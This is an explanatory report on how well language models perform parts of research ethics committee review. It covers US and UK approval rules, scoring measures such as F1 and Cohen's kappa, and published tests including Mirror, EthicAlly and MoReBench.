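# Can AI Models Review Research Ethics? How Rule-Based and Committee-Style Systems Have Been Tested Against General-Purpose Models

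## What does an ethics committee decide, and how can a machine be tested at it?

A research ethics committee must approve a study on human participants before it starts. In the United States, it is usually called an institutional review board, or IRB. According to the Medical Research Council's *Understanding health research*, a British application usually includes the study plan (or protocol), information sheets and consent forms for participants, a short CV of the lead researcher and, for some sponsors, proof of insurance. The committee checks these documents against the regulations and decides whether the study may go ahead. Researchers have begun to test whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do part of this work.

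Federally funded research in the United States falls under the Common Rule, a regulation that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reproduces in its *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A committee has at least five members, including one with mainly scientific concerns, one with mainly nonscientific concerns, and one with no tie to the institution. More than half of the members must attend a meeting, and a study passes if most of those present vote for it. The committee can approve the study, require changes first, or disapprove it, in which case it must give reasons and let the researcher respond. British committees follow the *UK Research Ethics Committee (REC) Policy Document* (2026), a joint policy of the Health Research Authority and the devolved administrations. They need five members at a meeting, including the chair and a lay member, and their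 opinion can be favourable, favourable with conditions, or unfavourable.

Before approving a study, an American committee must find that the study minimizes risks, selects participants fairly, obtains and documents consent, protects privacy and, where appropriate, monitors the data for safety. Vulnerable participants, such as children, need extra safeguards. Much of this is close to a checklist, but the committee must also judge whether the risks are "reasonable in relation to" the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge, and the regulation gives no scale for measuring either side. In that judgment, the committee should leave aside the long-range effects of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy. An American committee must also check that the procedures fit sound research design. Under the British policy, committees need not reconsider the quality of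 the science, which is the sponsor's responsibility, so a comment about a weak design may fall outside their job.

### Two routes and their delays

Many studies never reach a committee meeting. In expedited review, the chair, or one or more experienced members the chair picks, read the dossier and can approve the study or require changes, but only the full committee can reject it. A study qualifies if it poses minimal risk (roughly, no more than the risk of daily life or a routine check-up) and all its procedures are on a list published by HHS (1998), which includes small blood draws, saliva collection and surveys. Listed procedures don't guarantee minimal risk, so the reviewer still has to judge the particular plan. Riskier or unclear studies go to the full committee, and some low-risk work, such as many anonymous surveys of adults, is exempt from both kinds of review. Britain has a similar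 route called proportionate review, in which a sub-committee handles studies that raise no material ethical issues. British committees use "expedited" only for urgent cases, such as a public health emergency.

Review times depend heavily on the institution. Boston University Medical Campus's *IRB Review Times and User Satisfaction* (2026) reports a median time from submission to decision of 22 days for the nine new studies that went to the full committee in the third quarter of 2026, and 5 days for the 32 on the expedited route. The slowest study on each route took more than 100 days. Mount Sinai's *IRB Annual Dashboard* (2025) reports much longer medians for new studies, 73 days for the full committee and 45 for expedited review. In Britain, the median for the first three months of 2026 was 30 days for commercial studies and 27 for others, according to the Health Research Authority's *Research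 Ethics Committee review* (2026). The authority's page on the lighter route, *Proportionate Review* (2026), gives a median of 20 days for 2025, when 30% of studies took that route. Institutions count days differently, so these comparisons are rough.

The case for giving committees help rests more on the slowest reviews than on typical ones. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that argues for reform of the American system, describes a two-and-a-half-year wait for approval of a project on stored samples. But at Boston, 91% of researchers' survey responses for the first half of 2026 rated the review time acceptable. A fast reader would also shorten only part of the wait. Of Mount Sinai's 45 days for expedited review, the ethics office accounted for 20, and the study team, sponsors and other offices for the other 25. British committee members are unpaid volunteers, and each committee holds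 ten full meetings a year, so some applications wait for the next meeting. Of the 9,363 submissions to Mount Sinai's own committees in 2025, 1,158 were new studies, and most of the others were changes to approved studies or renewals.

### Three tasks in one dossier

In an invented example, a university team wants to question 400 pupils aged 14 to 16 about their sleep and collect their saliva for genetic tests. The American exemption for surveys does not cover ordinary surveys of children, so the study needs review. Surveys and saliva collection are both on the list for expedited review, whatever the participants' age. But HHS rules out expedited review where identifying participants could stigmatise them or damage their insurability, unless safeguards reduce the privacy risk to a minimal level. Genetic data on named teenagers might well be such a case, so even choosing the type of review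 takes some judgement.

A reader can find some defects without making any ethical judgment, by checking the submitted documents against a list of required items and against each other. Under the Common Rule, the consent form must state whether samples might be used in future studies once names are removed, and this team's form has no such statement. The protocol mentions one saliva sample per pupil, but the information sheet mentions two.

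Applying a regulation is harder. The team plans to get signed permission from parents and then enrol every pupil who does not object on the day. The plan is complete, but it breaks a rule. Under *§ 46.404 Research not involving greater than minimal risk* in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), HHS-funded minimal-risk research on children must include adequate provisions for the children's assent as well as their parents' permission. Assent means affirmative agreement, and under eCFR's *§ 46.402 Definitions* a mere failure to object does not count. To catch the violation, a reviewer has to notice that the rules on children apply (which depends on the local age of consent), find the definition of assent in a separate section from the requirement, and connect both to a sentence in the protocol that may not contain the word "assent".

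Other questions aren't settled by any rule. Suppose the tests can also reveal a gene variant that raises the risk of a serious disease in middle age. Should the team tell a fifteen-year-old, or the parents? The Common Rule requires the consent form, when appropriate, to state whether participants will receive clinically relevant results and on what conditions, but it doesn't settle whether they should receive them. Disclosure could help a family prepare, but it could also burden a teenager with knowledge that he or she would have refused as an adult. One careful committee might insist on disclosure, another might forbid it, and a third might ask the team to leave those genes out of the test.

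A program could be excellent at spotting the missing statement and useless on the gene variant. Results on one of these tasks are therefore a poor guide to performance on the others, so it matters which tasks a test includes.

### What the machines are

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict the next word or part of a word. It writes an answer by making these predictions one after another. A general-purpose model is one that people use as the developer supplies it. The user gives it a prompt, such as the whole sleep dossier followed by "list the ethical problems", and the model relies on what it learned in training.

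Developers can build on a general-purpose model in several ways. Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on examples from one field, such as questions and answers about research ethics. Retrieval leaves the model unchanged and uses a search program to find relevant passages, such as the federal definition of assent and the protocol's paragraph on enrolment, and add them to the prompt. In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which takes more time but often helps on problems with several parts. An agent is a model inside a software loop. It can carry out a step, such as searching a file, looking up a rule or querying another model, and then use the result to choose the next step. Several agents with different assigned roles can form a simulated committee.

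*Mirror* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Fudan University in Shanghai that combines fine-tuning, retrieval and agents. One mode checks a dossier against a rule base, which consists of regulations rewritten as separate rules that software can look up. The other mode simulates a full committee. The paper's comparison of both modes with general-purpose models is the fullest single test of machine ethics review so far.

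### Counting what a reviewer finds

Suppose the sleep dossier contains ten real problems. A model reports twelve, of which six are real. Its recall, the share of real problems that it found, is 6/10, or 0.60. Its precision, the share of its reports that were real, is 6/12, or 0.50. One of the false alarms might be a warning that the findings could change school starting times. An American committee should not consider long-range policy effects of this kind, even though the warning may be accurate.

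F1 combines the two figures into one, as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.50 × 0.60 / 1.10 = 0.55

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays near the lower of the two, so a model can't score well by flagging everything. If a model reported 100 problems, including all ten real ones, its recall would be 1.00 and its precision 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, but F1 is 0.18.

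F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, and a committee may not want that. For example, two models might be tested on the same ten problems. Model A finds nine and raises 18 false alarms, so its recall is 0.90, its precision 0.33 and its F1 0.49. Model B finds six and raises two false alarms, so its recall is 0.60, its precision 0.75 and its F1 0.67. Model B has a much higher F1, but it missed three more problems than model A while raising 16 fewer false alarms. Model A is therefore the better choice if one missed problem does more harm than about five false alarms (16 divided by 3). That is easily the case if the missed problem is that 400 teenagers never properly agreed to take part, and a false alarm takes a reviewer a few minutes to check. A variant called F2, which treats recall as twice as important as precision, reverses the ranking, with 0.67 for model A and 0.63 for model B.

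Ding and colleagues prioritize recall because they argue that missing an obligation is worse than checking extra rules. They therefore designed Mirror's rule-based mode to check every rule that might apply. But someone has to filter out the false alarms. If they are sent to researchers as queries, each one needs a reply, and at Mount Sinai more than half of the wait for expedited review is already spent outside the ethics office. A reviewer who has read 18 false alarms may also skim the next warning.

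### Agreement beyond chance

Measuring recall and precision requires a list of the real problems. Without one, a tester can still check whether two reviewers reach the same verdict. The raw percentage of matching verdicts can make reviewers seem more consistent than they are, because two reviewers who each give nearly every case the same verdict will often agree by chance.

Say that two reviewers each judge 100 study plans, and each requires changes to 90 and approves 10. They both require changes to 82 plans and both approve 2, so they agree on 84%. If each had handed out the same number of verdicts at random, they would still have agreed on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the most that was possible above chance:

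kappa = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what luck would produce. These two reviewers, for all their 84%, barely beat luck.

Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. The reviewers disagreed on 16 of 100 plans, or 0.16. Their 200 pooled verdicts include 180 for changes and 20 for approval, so the chance that two drawn at random differ is 2 × (180/200) × (20/199), or 0.181. Alpha is 1 − 0.16/0.181 = 0.12, close to kappa, as expected with two reviewers and a simple choice. Alpha's advantage is that it can also handle more than two judges, missing verdicts, and ratings on a scale, where a 4 against a 5 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

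Either statistic can also measure repeatability by comparing a model's verdicts from two runs. High agreement does not prove that the verdicts are correct, since two copies of one model that both miss the assent problem will agree perfectly.

### Where the right answers come from

Calculating recall and precision requires an answer key, in this case a list of the ten real problems. There are three common ways to get one.

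A tester can plant a flaw in a sound consent form, for example by deleting the statement about future use of samples, and then check whether the model finds it. This works very well for missing items. But planted flaws tend to be more clear-cut than natural ones, and they cover only what the tester thought of. The original dossier may also contain real faults that nobody planted. A model that correctly reports them will lose precision because they will be counted as false positives.

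Experts can label real dossiers instead. For Mirror's rule-based mode, Ding and colleagues had specialists review 100 anonymized real dossiers and mark the violated rules, the passages that proved each violation and the reasons. Such labels reflect the faults that researchers actually commit, but experts can overlook faults, and human committees are known to differ even on identical protocols. If only one expert labels each dossier, a tester cannot tell a model's error from a defensible disagreement.

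A past committee decision is useful as an answer key because it was the real outcome and covers the weighing of risks and benefits, which the other keys handle poorly. However, a model can match the verdict for different reasons. If a committee required changes because of the assent procedure, a model that required changes because of a spelling mistake would still match. The decision also reflects local habits and whatever the researchers told the committee in answer to its questions. American committees must keep minutes that record the reasons for any required changes and summarise the discussion of disputed points, but those minutes mostly stay in the institutions' files. British committees publish only a summary of each study and its outcome.

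Ding and colleagues found no public records of deliberation for testing Mirror's committee mode, so senior ethicists wrote ten fictional proposals with many conflicts that no rule resolves. The proposals had no answer key, so recall and precision can't be calculated for this mode. Instead, experts compared the systems' reports side by side and commented freely.

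## How well do general-purpose models find ethical problems in study plans?

The first direct tests appeared in 2024 and were small. In *Can artificial intelligence serve as an ethical decision-maker within committees?*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan summarise one in which they gave four language models seven validated case studies of simulated high-risk medical research. For each case, they asked about the eligibility criteria, the participants' vulnerability, the contents of the consent document, the balance of risks and benefits, and the justification for using a placebo.

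All four models answered every question, mostly in similar ways. But after a single prompt, some answers were weak on whether the placebo arm was suitable, what could harm the participants and how to reduce the risks. Further prompts produced better answers on all three points. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan treat this as a lesson in prompting technique, but the improvement is also hard to interpret. Someone who asks a model to look again at the placebo arm already suspects a problem there, so the question gives away part of the answer. A committee could ask the same full set of questions every time, but whoever wrote them would already have done some of the work of finding problems, and a problem missing from the list may go unnoticed.

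The models also drafted a consent document for each case. The drafts contained all the basic elements and would probably have passed a check for the required headings, but the researchers found jargon, understated benefits and missing risks in them.

*Assessing the Decision-Making Capabilities of Artificial Intelligence Platforms as Institutional Review Board Members* (2024), the other early study by the same pair, gave three AI platforms ten cases of committee work and compared the output with guidelines on good clinical practice, the international standard for running trials. The platforms identified breaches of the guidelines, conflicts of interest and vulnerable groups, and they suggested criteria for expedited review. They also drafted standard operating procedures, the written routines a committee follows, but drafting these is office work rather than review of a study plan.

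Both studies are now mainly of historical interest. Grohmann (2025) reports in *EthicAlly* that the models included GPT-3.5 and Claude Instant, which their developers have long since replaced. Grohmann also notes that the cases were already published, so they may have been in the models' training data, perhaps with expert commentary.

### How much the prompt gives away

Later tests are easier to compare when grouped by how much of the work the tester did before the model started. In extraction, the tester asks the model to find a fact stated in the document, such as the number of saliva samples in the protocol for the invented study of teenagers' sleep. In checklist checking, the tester supplies a requirement, such as that the consent form must say whether future studies might use the samples, and the model checks the document against it. In issue-spotting, the model gets the plan and perhaps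 a few broad headings, and has to find problems such as enrolling every pupil who does not object, without being told where to look.

Harder tasks are also harder to mark. Anyone can look up the number of samples, and two careful readers will usually agree on whether a statement is present, but two ethicists may well list different problems in the same study plan.

### Extraction from a Japanese trial protocol

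Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested how well ChatGPT extracted information from one protocol. The protocol, taken from a set of ten mock reviews that Japan's health ministry publishes for training, describes a phase II trial of the cancer drug trastuzumab in patients with advanced solid tumours and no standard treatment. The team built four customized versions of ChatGPT with fixed instructions: one for the objectives and background, one for the design, and two for the risks and benefits as given in the protocol and in the consent form. Each version ran ten times on GPT-4 and ten times on GPT-4o. One researcher compared every output with the original text.

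GPT-4o's account of the objectives matched the protocol fully in eight of the ten runs and partially in the other two. Its extracts on design, risks and benefits matched every time. GPT-4 did equally well on those three but fully matched the objectives in only three runs. A recurring error was shortening "trastuzumab BS" to "trastuzumab". In Japan the suffix marks a biosimilar, a close copy of the original drug, so a protocol can't use the two names interchangeably.

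These scores are good, but the task was easy. For the risks and benefits, the instructions even named the sections to read. The team also tried a plain request, asking GPT-4o to act as an IRB reviewer and extract the benefits for participants. Over ten runs, it listed the protocol's two benefits, better follow-up care and more treatment options, but also safeguards such as the protection of personal information and compensation for health risks. A committee that counted these safeguards as benefits would overstate what participants gain when weighing it against the risks.

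The figure for GPT-4 needs some caution. Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2024) reported seven full and three partial matches on the objectives in an earlier version of the work, *Ethical review of clinical research with generative AI*, but the published article has three full and seven partial. The two numbers may have been swapped by mistake, or the researcher may have marked more strictly the second time. Outsiders can't easily tell which happened, because there was only one rater and no agreed answer key.

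Fukataki and colleagues state that they did not test judgement. The ministry's set includes expert reviewers' reports on the mock studies, but the team did not use them as an answer key for spotting ethical problems, and nobody has publicly verified them. The findings do support a modest use, such as preparing a factual summary for committee members, provided that the files are cleanly formatted. ChatGPT had trouble with PDFs that had complex layouts or stored text as images, and its output became more stable after the team converted them to Word files with standard headings.

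Researchers are still working on extraction. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Review of Clinical Trial Informed Consent for Data Reuse*, Amugongo, Schaller and colleagues (2026) combined a language model with retrieval to review what trial consent forms say about reusing the data. Here too, the answer should appear somewhere in the forms.

### Checklist checking on British information sheets

*Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ChatGPT-4o and Microsoft Copilot on a task close to the routine work of a British ethics office. The models checked the participant information sheets from six clinical trial applications against Health Research Authority standards. Each model answered 32 fixed queries, and two blinded reviewers assessed the answers.

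Some of the queries are about style, such as whether the sheet defines every acronym at first use and keeps to British English. In many, the model must check whether the sheet has a certain section, for example on the right to withdraw or where to complain, and copy it out. Others include a standard paragraph on data protection, and the model must underline every departure from it, with a reminder to check that the square brackets are filled in.

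Claude was more accurate than ChatGPT and Copilot. It detected more departures from the guidance and had the lowest rate of invented content. The reviewers rated 77.6% of its answers "very good", compared with 56.7% for ChatGPT and 45.2% for Copilot. It was also the fastest, taking about 7 minutes on average, compared with 14 for ChatGPT and 23 for Copilot.

Six applications are a small sample, and a quality rating doesn't measure what share of the problems a model found. The serious error for an ethics office is passing a sheet that lacks a required section, and this is also the hardest error to catch. A model has to quote the passage when it marks a section as present, so a person can check that result in seconds. But a person has to read the sheet to check a finding that it matches the template.

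None of the 32 queries requires a judgement. One has the model confirm that there is a section on potential risks and extract it, but not assess whether the section covers all the risks or describes them fairly. An information sheet for the sleep study that warned of a dry mouth but left out the genetic findings would pass. The queries also cover only the sheet. A person could compare the model's count of face-to-face appointments with the protocol, but no query would reveal that the protocol includes one saliva sample and the sheet two.

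Within those limits, this result carries over best to real review, because the documents came from trial applications and an ethics office could reuse the queries unchanged. The British government's advisory committee on animal research is more cautious about its own field. In *Generative AI in animals in science*, its chair, Robinson (2026), listed a first screen against set criteria and an initial analysis of harms and benefits among the possible uses of language models, but advised reserving judgement on all of them.

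### Issue-spotting in invented studies

Mori, Watanabe and Kosugi (2025), in *Exploring ethical considerations in medical research*, asked the January 2023 version of ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, for the ethical considerations in invented studies. It could process only about 2,000 words, so they kept each description to 100 words or fewer. In one study, researchers would take blood from 50 dementia patients and look for a correlation between certain proteins and cognitive function. ChatGPT listed informed consent, confidentiality, risk, benefit, justice, deception, data management and placebos, although the study had no placebo. In another, 500 patients with depression would answer questions for an hour or two and have a brain scan. The list for that study was nearly identical, with mental health protection in place of placebos.

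The answer on the dementia study has a more serious gap. Under consent, ChatGPT wrote that participants must receive information and agree voluntarily. Some people with dementia can't do that, and a committee would want to know who will assess their capacity and who may decide for them. The only related point came under justice, where ChatGPT warned against recruiting solely from groups less able to consent. Mori and colleagues later asked whether it was necessary to consider dementia when giving explanations, but that question already pointed to the problem.

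Two research ethics experts discussed ChatGPT's output without scoring it. Mori and colleagues conclude that it raised relevant points about consent and invasive procedures but could not offer specific measures for psychological and broader ethical concerns. That conclusion seems fair, but they were more generous in taking ChatGPT's answer about Japan's guidelines for medical research as a sign of understanding. Asked whether it had learned the guidelines, ChatGPT replied that it had and described them as a group of documents that includes the Declaration of Helsinki and the Belmont Report, two foundational texts of research ethics. Neither the question nor the answer mentions Japan, and the reply looks like a guess from the guidelines' title.

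Generic lists like these can make recall misleading. Nearly every study on people raises issues of consent and privacy, so a model that always names them will score many hits without analyzing the plan.

Grohmann's EthicAlly used a much newer model and did much better. Grohmann heads the ethics committee of the Ludwig Boltzmann Gesellschaft, an Austrian research institution, and built the tool for social scientists, who often have no ethics committee in Austria. It sends the proposal, the discipline and the country to Claude Sonnet 4 with a long structured prompt, and returns a report with a risk score from 1 to 5. Claude wrote the first version of the prompt. EthicAlly uses no fine-tuning, so the test is essentially of a general-purpose model with careful instructions.

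Grohmann chose a setting and an ethical flaw for each of 25 proposals and had ChatGPT-4o write the text. Some proposals were fictionalised versions of real submissions. The flaws ranged from missing translations of the participant information to scientific racism and disguised conversion therapy, and Grohmann told ChatGPT to "hide them well, like someone is actually trying to deceive their REC". EthicAlly found the planted flaw in all but one proposal, a plan to give homeless people incentives to join the labour market. Grohmann sees that plan as an attempt to press people into a social norm, but concedes that many human reviewers would have found it harmless too.

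This is the best detection rate in any of these tests, but with only 25 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to nearly 100%. Grohmann also chose the flaws, built the tool and judged the answers. The proposals were new, so Claude can't have seen them in training, which is an advantage over published cases. But planted flaws tend to be clear-cut, and these were in tidy text written by another language model. Grohmann acknowledges that the method may miss the kinds of human error found in real submissions, and plans to test proposals written by people.

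One of EthicAlly's published reports is on a proposal in which a surgeon wants to interview up to 20 patients on his own ward about their recovery from joint replacement. The planted flaw is that patients who depend on him for care may not feel free to refuse. EthicAlly put this at the top of its report and recommended that an independent researcher do the recruiting and interviewing, which many committees would also ask for. It then gave the study the maximum risk score of 5 and called it unapprovable in its current form, although that one condition would probably fix the problem.

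The report also suggested considering whether to exclude patients whose pain medication might impair their judgement. In a study of people who have just had a joint replaced, that could remove much of the sample. The suggestion could be a false alarm or a useful prompt to think about when to ask for consent. Grohmann counted only whether the tool found the planted flaw, so extra suggestions like this did not affect the score. In at least one case, EthicAlly accepted a change to the usual consent procedure. A proposal for fieldwork with undocumented migrants replaced written consent with verbal consent because papers could put the migrants in danger.

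### Two ethicists and ten model reports

Walsh and Mustafaraj compared human and model reviews of a real study plan in *Comparing Human and LLM Ethical Analyses* (2025). A research group led by one of the authors wanted to collect YouTube and TikTok videos about "Sephora Kids", children who promote beauty products online, and study how the language in them had changed since 2020. Two trained ethicists independently reviewed the plan, which was about 1,700 words long. One had more than ten years' experience in clinical trials, and the other was a philosophy professor with more than five years on ethics committees. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in the free versions open to any researcher, each reviewed the plan five times.

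The ethicists and the models worked from nearly the same instructions, which suggested common headings such as informed consent, privacy and vulnerable populations. Two of the authors then sorted the contents of all twelve reports into 15 issues:

| Issue | Ethicists (of 2) | GPT-4o (of 5) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias in data collection | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Privacy of individuals | 2 | 5 | 5 |
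| Vulnerable participants | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Justification for waiving consent | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Harm to the community | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Bias in selecting subjects | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Transparency about methods | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Compliance with platform rules | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fit between question and methods | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm to the research team | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Environmental cost of AI tools | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether this is human-subjects research | 1 | 0 | 0 |
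| Data security | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Plan for sharing the findings | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Conflict of interest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The row on sharing the findings uses the numbers in the paper's text. The paper's table lists 5 and 0 there, the same as for bias in selecting subjects, but those numbers don't fit the paper's average of 7.6 issues per report for each model.

The ethicists raised twelve issues between them but shared only three, all of which appeared in all ten model reports. (The paper says eleven, but its lists add up to twelve.) Of the professor's ten issues, the clinical-trials ethicist found three, while GPT-4o reports averaged 6.2 and Claude reports 5.6. Of the clinical-trials ethicist's five issues, the professor found three, while GPT-4o reports averaged 3.0 and Claude reports 3.4. So on average, the models agreed with each ethicist at least as well as the ethicists agreed with each other.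 This is partly because a report with eight issues has more chances of a match than one with five. Still, it's a respectable result for free chatbots, and Hey and colleagues reasonably conclude that such a report could help a researcher who is still drafting a plan.

The evidence is weaker for use in a committee. The clinical-trials ethicist asked whether scraping public videos counts as research on human subjects. An American ethics office has to settle that early, because it determines whether the rules apply. The question appeared in none of the ten model reports. Hey and colleagues think that more runs or an explicit prompt might have brought it out, but an explicit prompt would again point the model to a problem it was supposed to find.

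The models' extra findings are just as hard to score. Seven of the ten model reports discussed data security, and neither ethicist did. Both experts may have overlooked it, or they may have seen nothing to add because the plan already promised secure storage and removal of identifying details. Hey and colleagues recorded which issues each report raised but did not judge whether each was worth raising. They note that a good review may contain no issues if the plan has none. Every model report contained between six and nine issues, most often eight, and they suspect that this regularity comes more from the usual length of a chatbot's answer than from the plan. The university's board had approved the study as exempt after its staff checked the precautions.

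### Disputes with a published answer

The comparison with two ethicists lacks an answer from a larger, independent group of experts, but a test on publishing ethics instead of study plans has one. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) advises journal editors and publishes its advice on anonymized cases. In *Navigating the ethical landscape of scholarly publishing*, Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan (2026) gave 12 of COPE's authorship cases from 2020 to Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, each with three different prompts. The two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 5 in seven areas, and their scores agreed substantially (a kappa of 0.76).

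Both models scored 5 out of 5 for advice that an editor could act on, and close to 5 for clarity and for avoiding invented content. On identifying the ethical issues, Gemini scored 3.91 and DeepSeek 3.82, among the lowest marks for either. Gemini's score fell to 3.55 with the shortest prompt. With only 12 cases, the differences between the models mean little, but both were better at presenting their reports than at identifying issues. This is a practical danger for a committee, because a reader can't tell from the quality of the writing whether the report is complete.

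In one case, two societies wanted to publish the same guideline in their own journals with the authors in different orders. Neither model proposed one of COPE's suggestions, which was to name the whole group as the author and list the members separately. Both models also tended to miss legal points. When an author stopped replying after a manuscript had been accepted, COPE's experts asked whether that author had signed a publishing agreement. Gemini, under the shortest prompt, suggested that a journal might in rare cases publish even if it could not reach the authors.

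COPE's cases and advice are public, so both models may have been trained on them. If they were, the scores overstate the models' ability and the omissions are more surprising. The models also proposed measures that COPE had not, such as training editors to de-escalate conflicts. Sridharan and Sivaramakrishnan count these as added value, though they would be false positives if the models were marked strictly against COPE's advice.

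### From a short plan to a full dossier

Neither Grohmann nor Hey and colleagues counted false alarms or included a control plan with nothing wrong in it, so we don't know how many comments an ethics office would have to read and discard. At 7.6 issues per report, the average in the Sephora Kids test, a model would produce about 8,800 comments on the 1,158 new studies that Mount Sinai's committees received in 2025. Researchers would benefit if most of those comments were sound, but if half repeated what the plans already covered, the office would have about 4,400 to dismiss.

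The material was also much shorter and simpler than a dossier. Mori and colleagues used descriptions of up to 100 words, and Hey and colleagues used a single proposal. EthicAlly's report on the surgeon's study correctly lists the information sheet and consent form as missing. A model that does well on one short text might still miss a contradiction between two long ones.

In *Large Language Models for Clinical Trial Protocol Assessments*, Shin, Bhat and Ramanathan (2025) had GPT-4o review the statistical plans in real trial protocols for 15 treatments and public health measures. This task is relevant to ethics review because American ethics committees must check a study's design. But two chatbots, ChatGPT and Grok, assessed the reviews, so a mistake that language models tend to share could go unnoticed.

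All the models in these tests are out of date. The newest, DeepSeek-V3.2, is from late 2025, and current models may well catch the problems that GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet missed. Testing them properly would take real dossiers, with consent forms and information sheets, and experts who list the problems before they see the model's report. Apart from the Mirror comparison, there seems to be no such published test. One reason is confidentiality. Fukataki and colleagues consider study documents too sensitive for cloud services such as ChatGPT, and Grohmann used invented proposals partly to avoid this problem.

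## What do benchmarks of moral reasoning show?

The tests on study plans used a few dozen cases at most. Philosophers and computer scientists have built much larger tests of moral reasoning, with answer keys written by experts and up to a thousand cases. These cases are everyday and professional dilemmas, so the results are mainly relevant to questions that no rule settles, like the one about the gene variant in the sleep study.

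The first of these benchmarks marked models' verdicts. ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether models could apply commonsense moral rules by comparing their classifications with fixed labels. This is easy to mark, but a model can match the label for a bad reason, just as it can when tested against past committee decisions. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey of the field by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticised existing tests for focusing on whether models match human judgements. By 2025, some researchers had begun to mark the reasoning instead.

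### How MoReBench marks an answer

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious benchmark, with 1,000 short dilemmas that each have their own rubric. In 586 of them, the model advises someone, such as a teacher who wonders whether to leave the profession. In the other 414, the model itself must decide what to do, for example as a chess tutor whose pupils have come to depend on it.

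The team recruited 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy. For each rubric, one expert wrote a draft and another revised it. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria, an average of 23 per case. Each criterion has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). It also belongs to one of five dimensions: identifying the relevant considerations, clear process, logical process (how the answer weighs the considerations against each other), helpful outcome and harmless outcome.

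One case resembles a research ethics problem. A team is climbing in the Himalayas to collect data on how the body adapts to altitude, and Alex, the most reliable climber, shows early signs of altitude sickness, including mild confusion. Turning back would protect Alex but lose the data. An answer earns three points for explaining that turning back could jeopardise a treatment for oxygen deprivation, and two for identifying Alex as the strongest climber. It loses three for recommending that the team leave Alex behind with its physiologist. None of the 20 criteria concerns what Alex wants or whether a confused climber can still decide, which are questions an ethics committee might well ask first.

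To mark an answer, a model judge compares it with one criterion at a time and replies only yes or no. Chiu and colleagues used GPT-oss-120b, a cheap open model that agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. A positive criterion counts as satisfied if the judge replies yes, and a negative one if it replies no. The score is the satisfied share of the total weight, ignoring minus signs:

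score = 100 × (weight of satisfied criteria) / (weight of all criteria)

(The paper prints a formula that would run from −1 to 1, but its explanation and results fit this version.)

Suppose a model gives this answer about the gene variant: "A pupil might later wish never to have learned this. On the other hand, a warning could help the family prepare. The team should discuss the matter carefully with a genetic counsellor." An invented rubric of four lines would produce these marks:

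| Criterion | Weight | Dimension | Judge | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the pupil might prefer not to know | +3 | Identifying | Yes | 3 |
| Explains whether the benefit of a warning outweighs that burden | +3 | Logical process | No | 0 |
| Recommends a definite policy on disclosure | +2 | Helpful outcome | No | 0 |
| Recommends telling the parents behind the pupil's back | −2 | Harmless outcome | No | 2 |

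The answer gets 5 of 10 points, so it scores 50. An empty answer would score 20, because it can't recommend anything harmful. In the full benchmark, negative criteria carry about a tenth of the weight, so an empty answer would score roughly 10.

### What the models scored

Chiu and colleagues tested 14 models on 500 of the cases and kept the other 500 private so that developers can't train on them. Scores for the final answers averaged 72.3 and ranged from 63.4 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 77.6 for the larger of two Qwen3 models. The models did best on harmless outcomes (85.1%) and worst on logical process (64.9%).

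The high mark for harmlessness means less than it seems to, because both harmlessness criteria in the Himalayan rubric are negative, meaning an answer passes them by leaving something out.

The paper's headline figures are lower because they come from thinking traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes in reasoning mode, which averaged 55.0. On logical process, the paper's text reports 41.5%, but the rows of its table average 47.9%. For commercial models, the traces were mostly summaries supplied by the developer, which can badly distort the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro satisfied only 26.9% of the criteria on logical process in its trace, but 67.5% in its final answer, which is above average. The final answers are the better guide because a committee would read the final report.

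Larger models did not reliably beat smaller ones from the same developer, and scores were at most weakly related to results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Chiu and colleagues conclude that progress on those tests does not predict moral reasoning. But the scores may also depend on the length of the answer as well as the model's ability. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and fewer than one criterion in ten is negative, so an irrelevant point rarely lowers the score. In the terms used for review reports, the benchmark measures recall but hardly measures precision.

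Chiu and colleagues tried to correct for this by dividing each model's score by the average length of its answers, in thousands of characters. On the corrected scale, Claude Sonnet 4 moves from last place to first because its answers were the shortest. The correction is too crude to settle which model reasons best, since it halves a model's score if its answers are twice as long, whatever the extra text contains.

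### Models as rubric writers

Zhu and Lazar (2026) give the main reply in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* They argue that a score of 60 or 70 means little without a human score for comparison, and that the experts never did the same task as the models. The experts listed at least 20 points that a good answer should contain, while the models had to give their reasoning and a decision.

Chiu and colleagues did collect something close to a human score. To check the rubrics, they asked experts to write strong answers of about 500 words to 30 of the cases. These averaged 53, and strong answers in favour of the opposite choice averaged 55, so the rubrics don't seem to favour either side. If these scores are on the same scale as the models', the experts scored well below the models' final answers, which were much longer, and about the same as the thinking traces, which were of similar length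 to the experts' answers. This supports Zhu and Lazar's suspicion that 70 is not a poor score.

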